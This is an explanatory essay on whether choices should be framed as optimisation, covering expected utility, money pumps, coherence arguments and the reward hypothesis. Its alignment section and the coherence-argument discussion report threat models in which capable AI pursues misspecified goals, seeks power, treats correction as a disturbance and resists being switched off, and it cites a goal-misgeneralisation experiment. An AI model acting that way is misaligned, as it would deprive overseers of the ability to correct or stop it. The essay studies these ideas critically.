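# Should forecasting and planning always be framed as optimisation? The arguments and the alternatives

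## What does it mean to frame a problem as optimisation?

To frame a problem as optimisation is to define a set of options, write down a function that gives each one a score, and look for the option with the highest or lowest score. Airlines use optimisation to build schedules, statisticians to fit models to data, and economists to describe how people spend their money. The general term for the function is the *objective*, though different fields also call it cost, loss, reward, utility or fitness.

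In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) traces the idea back to Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and take the end as given. In the seventeenth century Antoine Arnauld added uncertainty, proposing that people choose the action with the highest average value, weighting each outcome by its probability. In the twentieth century John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the idea its modern form by showing that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions can be viewed as maximising such an average. Artificial intelligence researchers adopted this as their account of what an intelligent machine does. Russell calls the result the "standard model", in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. Control theory, operations research, statistics and economics all work in much the same way.

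Researchers in decision theory, ethics and AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, still debate whether forecasting and planning should always be framed as optimisation. Much of the disagreement depends on what we are claiming when we frame a problem this way.

### The parts of an optimisation problem

In their lecture slides *Convex Optimization*, Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel write the general problem as minimising f₀(x) subject to fᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for each i. Here x is whatever the chooser controls, f₀ is the objective, and the other functions are constraints. They call an x that meets every constraint *feasible*, and the optimal value is the lowest value of f₀ that feasible options can reach or approach. Maximising an objective is the same as minimising its negative.

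In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker must decide whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. She scores being dry with her hands free at 10, being dry but carrying an umbrella at 5, and being wet at 0.

| Option | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
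| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The last column is the objective, expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number for how much the chooser prefers it. The *expected utility* of an act is the sum of the utilities of all its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome given the act. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

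Now suppose she scores the three outcomes 4, 2 and 8. Hands free is still best and wet is still worst, but taking the umbrella now comes to 4 and leaving it to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it becomes the better choice. The advice changes because the gap between carrying the umbrella and getting wet has shrunk from half the distance between best and worst to a third. Multiplying all the scores by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, never alters the verdict, but changing the relative gaps can. So to state an objective of this kind, the walker has to know how much she prefers one outcome to another, as well as how she ranks them.

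### Forecasts and plans in this form

Finding the figure of 0.6 can also be an optimisation problem. The options are now models, and the objective is a *loss*, which measures how badly a model's predictions fit what happened. Suppose it rained on six of the last ten comparable days, and each candidate model gives one fixed chance of rain, p. If the loss is the squared gap between p and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and a dry day as 0, the average loss is 0.6(1 − p)² + 0.4p². This is 0.33 when p is 0.9, 0.25 when p is 0.5, and 0.24 when p is 0.6, which is the lowest possible. Real forecasting models have far more than one adjustable number, and Boyd and colleagues add a second term to the objective that penalises complexity, but the problem has the same form.

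Planning fits the form when the options are *policies*, rules for what an agent does in each situation it may meet. If the chance of rain differs from morning to morning, a rule is more useful to the walker than a single decision. On her first scoring, taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 10(1 − p), so the best policy is to take it whenever p is above one half. On the second scoring, the threshold is two thirds. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error, the scores are *rewards*, numbers the system receives as it goes along. The system looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

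Forecasting the weather and deciding whether to carry an umbrella are separate problems because the umbrella has no effect on the weather. Forecasting and planning are harder to separate for a company or a research programme, because the plan is partly a prediction of what the planner will do.

A problem written this way can also still be very hard to solve. Boyd and colleagues answer "generally, no" when asked whether one can solve an optimisation problem. The main exception is convex problems, in which the objective never curves downwards and for which reliable methods exist. For most others, including the training of neural networks, people use local methods, which improve a solution until they find none better nearby. In practice, "optimised" often means only that the solution has reached this point, and local methods give no information about how far it falls short of the best one.

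### Three claims that travel together

Someone who calls a choice an optimisation problem may be making any of three claims.

*Optimisation as description* is the claim that a system's behaviour can be written as maximising some function. Boyd and colleagues give several examples: a person who maximises expected utility, an organism that maximises its reproductive success, a cell whose reaction rates maximise growth, and a circuit whose currents minimise total power. They call the first three very crude models, but ones that often work very well. The circuit's currents settle at the minimum without anything comparing alternatives.

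*Optimisation as standard* is the claim that choices should be judged by how well they score on an objective. *Optimisation as procedure* is the claim that choices should be made by searching for the highest-scoring option. Philosophers have long drawn this distinction when discussing utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best total consequences for wellbeing. It answers the objection that nobody could calculate all the consequences of every act, because most utilitarians never asked anyone to, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its entry on consequentialism. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick all denied that people must consult the principle before each act. They offered it as a test of whether an act was right, much as the laws of physics determine where a golf ball lands even though the golfer calculates no forces. Similarly, the measure of a good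 investment is its total return, but the best way to choose one may still be to buy an index fund and leave it alone.

Optimisation can describe a person's behaviour, and serve as a standard for judging it, without being the procedure she follows. Imagine a walker who keeps an umbrella in her bag from October to March and never looks at a forecast. If the chance of rain is above one half on all those mornings, she behaves exactly as the maximising policy would have her behave. She may also agree that expected utility is the right test of her habit, and that the habit passes. Yet she doesn't calculate which choice maximises expected utility, and would be foolish to start, because the effort of checking and calculating every morning outweighs the benefit.

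A forgetful walker leaves his umbrella behind on wet mornings and admits that this was a mistake by his own lights. He accepts the standard, although the description is false of him. Real people resemble him fairly often. Expected utility theory makes faulty predictions about many actual choices, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that does not settle how people ought to choose. A third walker runs the calculation on her phone and sees that she should take the umbrella, but leaves it at home because she promised to lend it to a neighbour. She uses the procedure but rejects the standard, because she does not think the promise is one more quantity to enter in the sum.

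Some critics reply that a standard nobody consults has lost its force. The usual answer is that people still use the standard when they choose between habits and rules of thumb or revise the ones they have. That seems right for the walker who keeps an umbrella in the bag, who can check once a year whether the habit is worth keeping. But the answer assumes that someone can tell, at least roughly, how well a habit meets the standard, and in some problems nobody can.

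### How widespread the habit is

In ordinary talk, people tend to treat the three claims as one. Goree, in *Tracing the Origins of Optimizationism*, describes this among his fellow computer scientists. Their job is to pick models that maximise a performance metric, but they also look for the food with the most health per dollar, wonder which playback speed gives the most enjoyable video per hour, and assume that students minimise the work needed for a good grade. Goree calls this outlook "optimizationism". He objects to concluding that an option is best because it scores highest on a characteristic one has picked, and to the comfort of being able to say afterwards that the choice was objective. He does not object to the mathematics or to its use in research.

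He supports this with a history. Legendre and Gauss devised the method of least squares in the early nineteenth century to get good estimates from error-prone measurements, and Goree finds no sign that Gauss applied it to society or to his own life. Later in the century, Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and others applied ideas of optimality to human populations, and eugenics developed alongside modern statistics. In the twentieth century, operations research brought optimisation to decisions in business, government and war, and computer science developed alongside those applications. This is the weaker half of the essay. Goree says he is not a historian and has not researched the question fully, and optimisation may still be a good habit despite this history. His main point does not depend on the history. The walker who scored her outcomes 5, 0 and 10 made the hard judgement when she chose those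 scores, and slightly different scores would have given the opposite answer while seeming just as rigorous.

Goree wants to keep optimisation as a tool but drop it as a goal, and he illustrates the difference with two artists. Gary Greenfield breeds images by computer, discards those that score poorly on a numerical measure of beauty, and shows those that score highest. Bob Bosch lays out imaginary cities so that a near-shortest route through all of them draws a portrait. Bosch also runs an optimiser, but the length of the route doesn't measure how good the picture is, and he leaves that unmeasured.

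### Optimising systems

Describing a system as optimising is not very informative unless some systems don't fit the description. In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint proposes a definition that excludes many systems. He defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move from any of a broad set of starting configurations (the basin of attraction) towards a much smaller set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when disturbed on the way.

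Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two by minimising (x² − 2)². It starts from a guess of 1, where the slope of that function is −4, moves the guess a small step downhill to 1.004, and repeats until the slope is almost zero. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, the next steps correct for it and the answer still comes out at 1.41421. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. A negative first guess leads to minus the square root of two, and a guess of zero stops the program at once because the function is flat there, so Flint overstates when he writes that the first guess can be any number. He does say elsewhere in the essay that basins have edges. A team of builders with a blueprint also passes the test, since they will put back a wall that someone removes overnight. So does a tree, which keeps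 growing after losing a branch. Billiard balls fail, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest, and so does a satellite, which stays in whatever new orbit a push gives it.

This differs from an optimisation algorithm, which is a program that outputs a solution, or something close to one, to a problem that somebody has stated. The tree meets Flint's test even though nobody stated a problem for it, and a program can solve a stated problem without meeting the test. For example, a program that works out 5 and 4 for the two umbrella options, compares them and prints "take" has solved its problem, but if the 5 is changed to a 3 halfway through, it prints "leave". Among algorithms, only iterative methods that keep correcting themselves pass Flint's test, and this program makes a single comparison. The test also distinguishes between two walkers who behave identically when nothing disturbs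 them. If the umbrella is hidden, one hunts for it or buys another, while the other, who carries it only from habit, walks out without noticing.

Flint's definition differs from an earlier one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who measured optimisation by how improbable an outcome would be without an agent that prefers it. Flint's definition doesn't require an agent, or a line between the part that optimises and the part being optimised. One can draw that line for a robot that moves a vase, but not for a tree. The robot is also *retargetable*, meaning that a tiny change to its memory would make it move the vase somewhere else just as persistently.

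A critical review posted beneath the essay makes two objections to Flint's definition. First, the definition only sorts configurations into targets and non-targets, whereas an objective grades all of them. Second, it leaves out learning. According to the reviewer, an agent can steer towards its goal without knowing in advance what sort of world it is in, and a definition without that feature puts bacteria and runaway global warming in the same class as dangerous AI. The second objection is a good one against using the definition to identify AI risk, as Flint partly does. It is weaker against using the definition only to say when "this system is optimising" is a claim that could be false.

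### Why alignment researchers care

Persistence is useful when the target is right, but in a standard picture of AI risk, a very capable system persistently pursues a target that is slightly or badly wrong and treats attempts to correct it as disturbances to overcome. Russell argues that catastrophe requires only a highly competent machine and people who cannot state their preferences completely and correctly, not machine consciousness or spontaneous malice. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that agents much more intelligent than people would plausibly have reason to seek power over humans if their objectives were problematic, because power is useful for so many ends. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews threat models with the same two elements, a misaligned goal and the usefulness of power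 for almost any goal. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) makes the milder point that even with one user whose preferences are fixed and well defined, a small error in the specification can give unacceptable results if the system rigidly optimises for the literal specification.

The objective that people write down may also differ from the *optimisation target*, which is the outcome that an agent or a training process actually pushes towards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The stated objective was good, but the agent had learned to pursue something else that coincided with it during training.

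All of this depends on optimisation as a description of what a system does. The argument about power applies to the extent that a system steers towards some target across many situations, and whether current AI models do this is unsettled. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute, scientists still largely do not understand what coherent goals, if any, today's most advanced systems have, and alignment research in practice focuses on their behaviour. One can accept Russell's warning about machines built to maximise a fixed objective and still doubt that a particular language model is such a machine.

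## Can every choice be described as maximising something?

The best case for saying yes rests on the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. It starts with preferences and derives the scores from them. Suppose someone compares *lotteries*, each of which is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Her choices maximise the expected value of some utility function if, and only if, her preferences meet four conditions, or axioms:

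- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence*: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, provided that what she gets otherwise is the same.
- *Continuity*: if she prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.

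On this account, a person's utilities describe the gambles she would accept, as the walker with the umbrella shows. She most likes being dry with her hands free, least likes being wet, and ranks carrying the umbrella in between. By continuity, some chance of the best outcome, with a soaking otherwise, is exactly as good to her as carrying the umbrella. If that chance is one half, we can score the best outcome 1, the worst 0 and the umbrella 0.5. By independence, we can replace carrying the umbrella with that gamble in any option that includes it. When the chance of rain is 0.6, leaving the umbrella at home gives her a 0.4 chance of the best outcome, and taking it is as good as a 0.5 chance, so she takes it. If carrying it were only as good as a one-third chance, she would leave it. Umbrella scores of 0.5 and one third correspond to the two scorings in the earlier example, rescaled to run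 from 0 to 1.

### Money pumps

The theorem doesn't show that anyone has to satisfy the axioms. The usual argument that people should is the *money pump*, a series of trades in which someone who breaks an axiom pays for something they could have kept for free.

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) begins with a job offer in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, contract B an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B, and B to C, because each step up in rank brings more prestige for slightly less money. But he prefers C to A, because the difference in pay over two steps is large. He starts with A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, $20 to swap C for B, and $20 to swap B for A. He welcomes each trade, but ends with the contract he started with and $60 less.

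A candidate who knows the dean's plan can protect himself by stopping at C, because he can see that taking B will lead him to pay for A again. Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The dean now announces that the candidate may pay $20 to keep A and end the meeting. If he refuses, the dean will offer him B in exchange for A, and if he refuses that, C in exchange for A. The candidate reasons backwards. At the last step he would take C, since he prefers it to A. The second step is therefore a choice between B and C, and he would take B. That makes the first step a choice between B and keeping A for $20. If he prefers A to B by more than $20, he pays, although he could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer.

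People who break independence fall into a similar trap. Imagine someone who prefers an apple to a banana, but prefers a ticket that gives her a banana on heads and chocolate on tails to one that gives her an apple on heads and chocolate on tails. She holds the banana ticket. A dealer says that if the coin lands heads, he will offer her an apple for her banana unless she pays him a penny now. She knows she would accept the apple, which would turn her ticket into the one she likes less, so she pays. She could have kept both the ticket and the penny by refusing the apple.

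Gustafsson also constructs a money pump against preferences that violate completeness, but for continuity he has only something close to one. Someone who prefers two candy bars to one, but would not accept any risk of death to get the second, violates continuity. That person would pay a fixed sum to remove a risk of death, however tiny. This looks odd when the risk is small enough, but the payment does remove the risk.

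All these arguments assume that at each step only the options still open should matter. Gustafsson defends this assumption against people who would make a plan and stick to it. He must also answer someone who says that "A for $20, when I could have had it free" is a different outcome from "A with $20 less", and a worse one. If people may divide outcomes this finely, no series of choices is inconsistent. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. This rules out that defence, but the test for consistency now depends on a judgement about which differences it is reasonable to care about.

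### A description that fits everything

Without such a restriction, it is trivial to find something that an agent maximises. Suppose an outcome is a whole history, meaning everything the agent observes and does. For any policy, we can then define a utility function that gives 1 to a history if every action in it matches the policy and 0 otherwise. The policy always scores 1, the highest possible score. The forgetful walker who leaves his umbrella behind on wet mornings maximises a function that gives 1 to histories in which he forgets it on exactly those mornings. The candidate who lost $60 to the dean maximises a function that ranks losing $60 in that way above everything else.

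The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues that any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function, and his *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019) discusses what this means for AI design. A reader commented beneath the essay that the behaviour of anything, including rocks and screwdrivers, could be specified this way, and Shah agreed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* similarly notes that, whatever an agent has been observed to do, it could have a utility function that rates that history above all others.

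So if we know only that a machine maximises some function of its history, we can't rule out any next move. To write down the function, we must already know what the machine's policy does in every situation.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts that his argument is technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between the axioms and goal-directed behaviour. One way to look for this connection is to require that the function being maximised is simple. "It plays to win" is a short description of a chess program, and it lets a good player predict moves in positions that nobody has seen before. The function that scores 1 for matching the program's policy is as long as the policy itself, and doesn't help a spectator predict moves in a new position. Shah also relies on simplicity when he distinguishes agents with a definite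 utility function from systems that maximise no simple one. But the theorem does not show that a system maximises a simple function, or that it returns to its course after a disturbance, as Flint requires of an optimising system. These are additional claims about the system, and they may be false.

### Goals as rewards

Reinforcement learning uses a more restricted kind of function, so the claim that such functions can express every goal is more interesting. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, received over time. In the standard version the reward is *Markov*, meaning it depends only on the agent's current situation and action.

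Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. They found such tasks for each of the three kinds of task specification they considered: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of the paths an agent might take.

A small example shows why. A delivery robot passes through two doorways in turn, over and over, and can keep left or right at each. Its designer wants it to keep to the same side at both and doesn't mind which. Call the rewards for left and right L₁ and R₁ at the first doorway, and L₂ and R₂ at the second. If left-left and right-right are both optimal, with M as the highest possible total for a round, then

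L₁ + L₂ = M and R₁ + R₂ = M.

Adding these and regrouping gives

(L₁ + R₂) + (R₁ + L₂) = 2M.

The two brackets are the totals for left-right and right-left, the policies the designer does not want. Neither can be more than M, so both must equal M, and the rewards give the robot no reason to avoid weaving from side to side. Discounting later rewards doesn't change this result, because it only multiplies the terms by fixed weights.

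Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, on which the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each beats every unacceptable one. Some tasks that fail the stricter standard meet this one. For example, if the designer objects only to right-right, a slightly lower reward for keeping right at each doorway is enough. The matching task still fails, because the values of the two wanted policies add up to the same total as those of the two unwanted ones, so the wanted policies can't both beat both unwanted ones. Abel and colleagues' own task requires opposite actions in the two states, which is the matching task with the labels swapped at one doorway. They give "always move in the same direction" on a grid as another example.

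To see how common such tasks are, they drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward. The proportion with a reward fell as the acceptable policies became more different, though the researchers warn that this trend may depend on the environments they chose. One of their impossible cases is less troubling because its two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches, so a designer who cares about results has little reason to prefer one to the other.

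### What a longer memory buys

The obvious reply is to let the reward depend on the past. The designer can pay the robot 1 at the second doorway whenever it keeps to the side it used at the first. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, show that this remedy is general. If a designer's preferences over histories satisfy the four axioms, they have a utility function u. The reward for a step t that follows a history h can then be the amount by which the step changes the utility:

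r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

When we add up these rewards, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the whole history minus the utility of the starting point.

This reward can require a lot of memory. With two choices at each step, there are over a million possible histories after twenty steps, and the reward may treat every one of them differently. Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent or observer with limited resources may be unable to compute it, and Abel and colleagues doubt that it is reasonable to ask an agent to learn it. The robot has to remember only which side it last used, but its designer has to know in advance that this is the fact that matters. For a task such as "treat customers consistently", working out what to remember may be most of the problem.

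The main theorem of Bowling and colleagues states exactly when a designer can do without memory. Preferences over histories have a Markov reward if and only if they satisfy the four axioms and a fifth, *temporal γ-indifference*. Take two histories and put the same step in front of both. The fifth axiom requires that this multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the step added. When it holds, the utility of a step t followed by a history h is

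u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h).

The robot's task breaks this rule. At the second doorway, left is better than right if the robot went left at the first, but worse if it went right. Multiplying a preference by a number between 0 and 1 can weaken or remove it, but can't reverse it.

Other goals violate an earlier axiom, independence. For example, a taxi company might want as many trips as possible, provided that its average safety score is not below zero. A cautious plan gives 1 trip and a safety score of 0, and a fast plan gives 3 trips and a score of −1. The company prefers the cautious plan because the fast one breaks the constraint. It could also mix each plan half and half with staying parked, which gives no trips and a score of 1. The cautious mixture then averages 0.5 trips and the fast one 1.5. Both meet the constraint, so the company now prefers the fast mixture, and this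 reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give an example in which a constrained goal also violates continuity.

The company's problem is still an optimisation problem in the ordinary sense, since it has an objective and a constraint. So the reward hypothesis is stronger than the claim that goals involve optimising something, because it says that goals fit one particular form of optimisation. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the hypothesis also has to rule out goals whose parts are incomparable or incommensurable. Bowling and colleagues have identified what a person must accept in order to hold the hypothesis, but they don't claim to have shown that it is true or false.

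### Will capable agents maximise expected utility?

Some writers on AI risk use the theorem and the money pumps to predict how advanced AI will behave. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an influential statement of this line of thought, starts from a reasonable doubt: the popularity of expected utility among academics gives an AI no reason to use it. The *coherence argument* tries to provide a reason, and it has three premises:

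1. An agent that we cannot represent as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a *dominated* strategy, which is worse than some available alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
3. Knowing that a system maximises expected utility lets us predict important things about it, for example that it will acquire resources and resist being switched off.

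The philosopher Adam Bales rejects all three, as Riley Harris explains in a summary of Bales's paper *Will AI avoid exploitation?*

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley concentrates on the first and finds that none of the results cited in its support states it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which describe sets of bets that guarantee a loss, constrain degrees of belief, not preferences. The complete class theorem does connect avoiding domination with maximising expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. That leaves the money pumps, whose assumptions people can dispute.

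Thornley disputes the pump for completeness. Imagine an agent that has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still has none when a dollar is added to the egg. If the agent were indifferent between the egg and the album, the extra dollar would make it prefer the egg. A dealer offers the agent the album in exchange for the egg and the dollar, and then offers the egg alone in exchange for the album. The agent has no objection to either trade, so it may end up a dollar worse off. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, it would then refuse the egg alone. He shows that if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it knows which offers are coming, this policy protects it from every pump of this kind without making it act against a preference. He adds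 that Gustafsson's pumps for the other axioms depend on completeness, so doubts about completeness weaken those pumps too.

Gustafsson, given his assumption about open options, would reply that once the egg and the dollar have gone, their past availability should not affect the agent's choice. This is somewhat persuasive as advice to a person, but much less so as a prediction about machines. An engineer can build a system that remembers what it turned down, and remembering doesn't leave the system worse off by its own preferences. Another reply is that an agent that refuses the egg behaves as if it preferred the album, so its preferences have become complete in practice. That describes this one trade correctly, but the same agent might accept the egg if it had received the album as a gift, so its choices don't reveal a fixed ranking of the two.

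Thornley's policy doesn't protect an agent with cyclic preferences, like the candidate's, because his proof assumes transitivity. So part of the first premise still holds. Bales finds another gap, which is that nobody has a true money pump for continuity. An AI that regarded infinite suffering as infinitely bad might pay to avoid even the smallest chance of it, and it is hard to see why that would make the AI incompetent. One could use a theorem that doesn't require continuity, but weaker axioms produce a description that rules out less.

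Thornley and Shah seem to disagree because they mean different things by an outcome. Thornley says that some agents cannot count as maximisers of expected utility, given their preferences over things like eggs and albums, while Shah says that every agent counts as one if outcomes are whole histories. Both meanings cause problems for the coherence argument. If outcomes are things like eggs, its first premise needs assumptions that an AI may not satisfy. If outcomes are whole histories, the first premise holds, because every agent maximises something, but the third premise fails.

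The second premise rests on the pressures of development. Companies spend heavily on making their systems capable and keep only the ones that perform well, and a system that keeps losing things it values will perform badly. But these pressures act only on losses that happen. If nobody offers a system the trades that would exploit it, its preferences about those trades cause no losses, and removing the inconsistency would take effort.

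Defenders of the third premise can make a weaker claim. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that there is still a push towards goal-directedness, meaning a tendency to do whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. The most convincing reason to expect this push is the way AI systems are trained. If developers grade a system on later results, such as whether its software works, strategies that go round in circles score poorly, and training will tend to remove any preference for pointless histories. This is a good argument, but it depends on how people train AI systems and doesn't need the theorem.

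### What the theorem tells a builder

A representation theorem gives someone who already has consistent preferences a compact way to store them. Ten possible outcomes allow infinitely many lotteries, but ten numbers, one for each outcome, are enough to settle every choice between them. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient procedure for turning preferences that satisfy their five axioms into a reward. Abel and colleagues give one that either finds a reward for a task in a known, finite environment or reports that none exists. Both procedures need someone to supply the preferences or the task first. A designer who doesn't know how much safety to give up for speed won't learn it from the theorem.

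The theorem also doesn't determine how a machine must work internally. Shah points out that a programmer can write an algorithm that selects actions without searching through them and rating their consequences on a simple, explicit function, and no coherence argument rules this out, even for a very intelligent system. He expects that superintelligent systems would probably be goal-directed by default, because such systems are economically efficient, but he concludes that researchers should look for efficient alternatives. In the discussion beneath the essay, Wei Dai replied that the alternatives must be both safe and efficient, and might end up approximating goal-directed agents under competitive pressure. He added that a body of theory about goal-directed agents already exists, whereas researchers would have to develop a theory of the alternatives from scratch. Shah agreed with much of this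 but remained more hopeful about the alternatives. They disagree about what engineers can build and with what trade-offs, and both could accept every theorem described here without changing their minds.

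## Which problems resist the optimisation framing?

A designer using the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem must supply complete preferences. In practice she also needs a list of options and, where the results are uncertain, probabilities. Critics of optimisation point to problems in which one of these is missing, or in which the objective is clear but aiming at it makes success less likely. These problems count against different claims, and some are weaker objections than the critics suppose.

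### Options that cannot be ranked

Suppose a school has to appoint a physics teacher. One candidate knows far more physics, and the other is much better with pupils who struggle. After a long discussion, the panel does not think that either is the better appointment. It then learns that the first candidate has also taken a short course in astronomy, which is a small point in her favour. If the two had been exactly equal, the course would make her the better appointment, because anything better than one of two equals is also better than the other. But the panel still does not think she is better, so the candidates were not equal.

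Philosophers call this the *small-improvement argument*. Thornley's agent, with its egg and its wedding album, has the same pattern of preferences. No single utility function can represent this pattern, because it would have to give the two options equal utility, and a small improvement to either one would then give it higher utility than the other.

The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks such options are still comparable. According to Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she accepts that one length or weight must be greater than, less than or equal to another, but denies that this holds for values. She adds a fourth relation, *parity*, for comparable options that are not equal even though neither is better.

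Chang's argument for parity begins with a third candidate who is only slightly good with struggling pupils and knows little physics. He is plainly worse than the first candidate, so people can compare these two kinds of strength. He then improves by small steps until he matches the second candidate. Chang holds that no small step could make a comparable pair incomparable, so the first and second candidates must be comparable too. This premise is open to doubt, because similar reasoning would show that a heap of sand is still a heap after someone has removed it grain by grain.

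Many of a real panel's hard choices surely arise because one candidate is better and the panel doesn't know which. Some would say this explains all hard choices, but Chang has a good reply, which is that some choices stay hard when there is nothing left to find out. Someone who has just tasted a cup of tea and a cup of coffee knows how much she likes each, and may still judge that neither tastes better and that a slightly better tea wouldn't taste better than the coffee either. The philosopher John Broome suggests instead that "better than" is vague in these cases. Vagueness and parity have much the same consequence for someone designing a decision procedure, who has no complete ranking to work from in either case.

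The economist Amartya Sen showed how to choose when some options cannot be ranked. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), he calls an option *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other, and *maximal* if no other is better. A donkey that cannot rank two haystacks has no optimal choice, because neither haystack is at least as good as the other. But both are maximal, and eating either is better than starving.

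We can apply this to the panel by giving it a range of objectives. Suppose its members score each candidate out of ten on knowledge and on support for pupils. They agree only that knowledge should have a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, with the rest going to support. One candidate counts as better than another if her weighted score is higher at every weight in that range.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Support | Total, knowledge at 0.4 | Total, knowledge at 0.6 |
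|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 5 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| First, with the course | 9.2 | 5 | 6.68 | 7.52 |
| Second | 5 | 9 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| A weaker all-rounder | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The course improves the first candidate, but not enough to make her better than the second. A large improvement would settle the choice, since she would win at every weight if her score for support rose to 7. The weaker all-rounder loses to everyone, so this is still a form of optimisation, but it ends with a shortlist of two.

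A program with one fixed weight never produces such a shortlist. At a weight of 0.5, both candidates score 7 without the course. A short course in astronomy raises the first candidate's score to 7.1 and decides who gets the job, and the program gives no sign that the choice was hard. Chang worries about this kind of failure. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports a February 2025 talk in which Chang described two fundamental mistakes about human values in the design of AI. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* explains that most AI systems assume one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another, and presents Chang's alternative, which also allows options to be on a par.

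Chang wants people to make the decision in these cases. She believes that people facing options on a par can commit to one of them, and that the commitment gives them a new reason to prefer it. If so, a machine could not find the right answer by studying the panel more closely, because there would be no right answer until the panel committed. One can accept the practical proposal without accepting this theory, since a program that uses a range of weights can also identify hard cases and pass them to the panel. But somebody has to set the range. If it is too wide, the panel will have to decide nearly everything, and if it is too narrow, the program will settle hard cases without flagging them.

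An agent with incomplete preferences is vulnerable to the money pump for completeness only if it ignores what it has already turned down. Caspar Hare's *Take the Sugar* (2010) describes a different difficulty, which arises even when nobody is offering trades. Adapted to Thornley's example, a coin toss has decided which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone has added a dollar to the left-hand box. That box offers the same chances of the egg and the album as the other, plus a dollar. But whichever way the coin fell, the agent has no preference between the contents of the two boxes, so it might conclude that either will do and leave the dollar behind. An agent with a range of utility functions can avoid this mistake by comparing expected utilities, because the left-hand box has a higher expected utility on every function that values the dollar.

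Options that can't be ranked against each other count against optimisation as a standard if that standard requires a single objective that always identifies a best choice. Optimisation remains largely usable as a procedure, because a search can still eliminate weaker options. Unrankable options don't affect optimisation as a description in the weakest sense, because any behaviour can be described that way.

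### Ends that form during the work

In some problems, people discover or settle what they want while they work. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, called these *wicked problems* in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) and contrasted them with tame ones, such as solving an equation or finding checkmate in five moves, where the task is clear and people can tell whether it has been done.

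Rittel and Webber list ten features of wicked problems. Among other things, a wicked problem has no definitive statement, no complete list of possible solutions and no rule for when to stop. It also has no final test of a solution, because the effects keep spreading. Planners also cannot experiment freely, since a motorway built as a trial cannot easily be undone.

Rittel and Webber use poverty as an example. A planner might define it as low income and then ask what causes low income. The cause might be a weak regional economy, a lack of skills or poor health, and each diagnosis suggests its own remedy and measure of success. Choosing a diagnosis therefore settles much of the solution. Rittel and Webber apply this to optimisation, where a model needs a set of possible solutions, some constraints and a measure of performance. They argue that setting these up is the wicked part of the problem,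 and probably more important than the search that follows.

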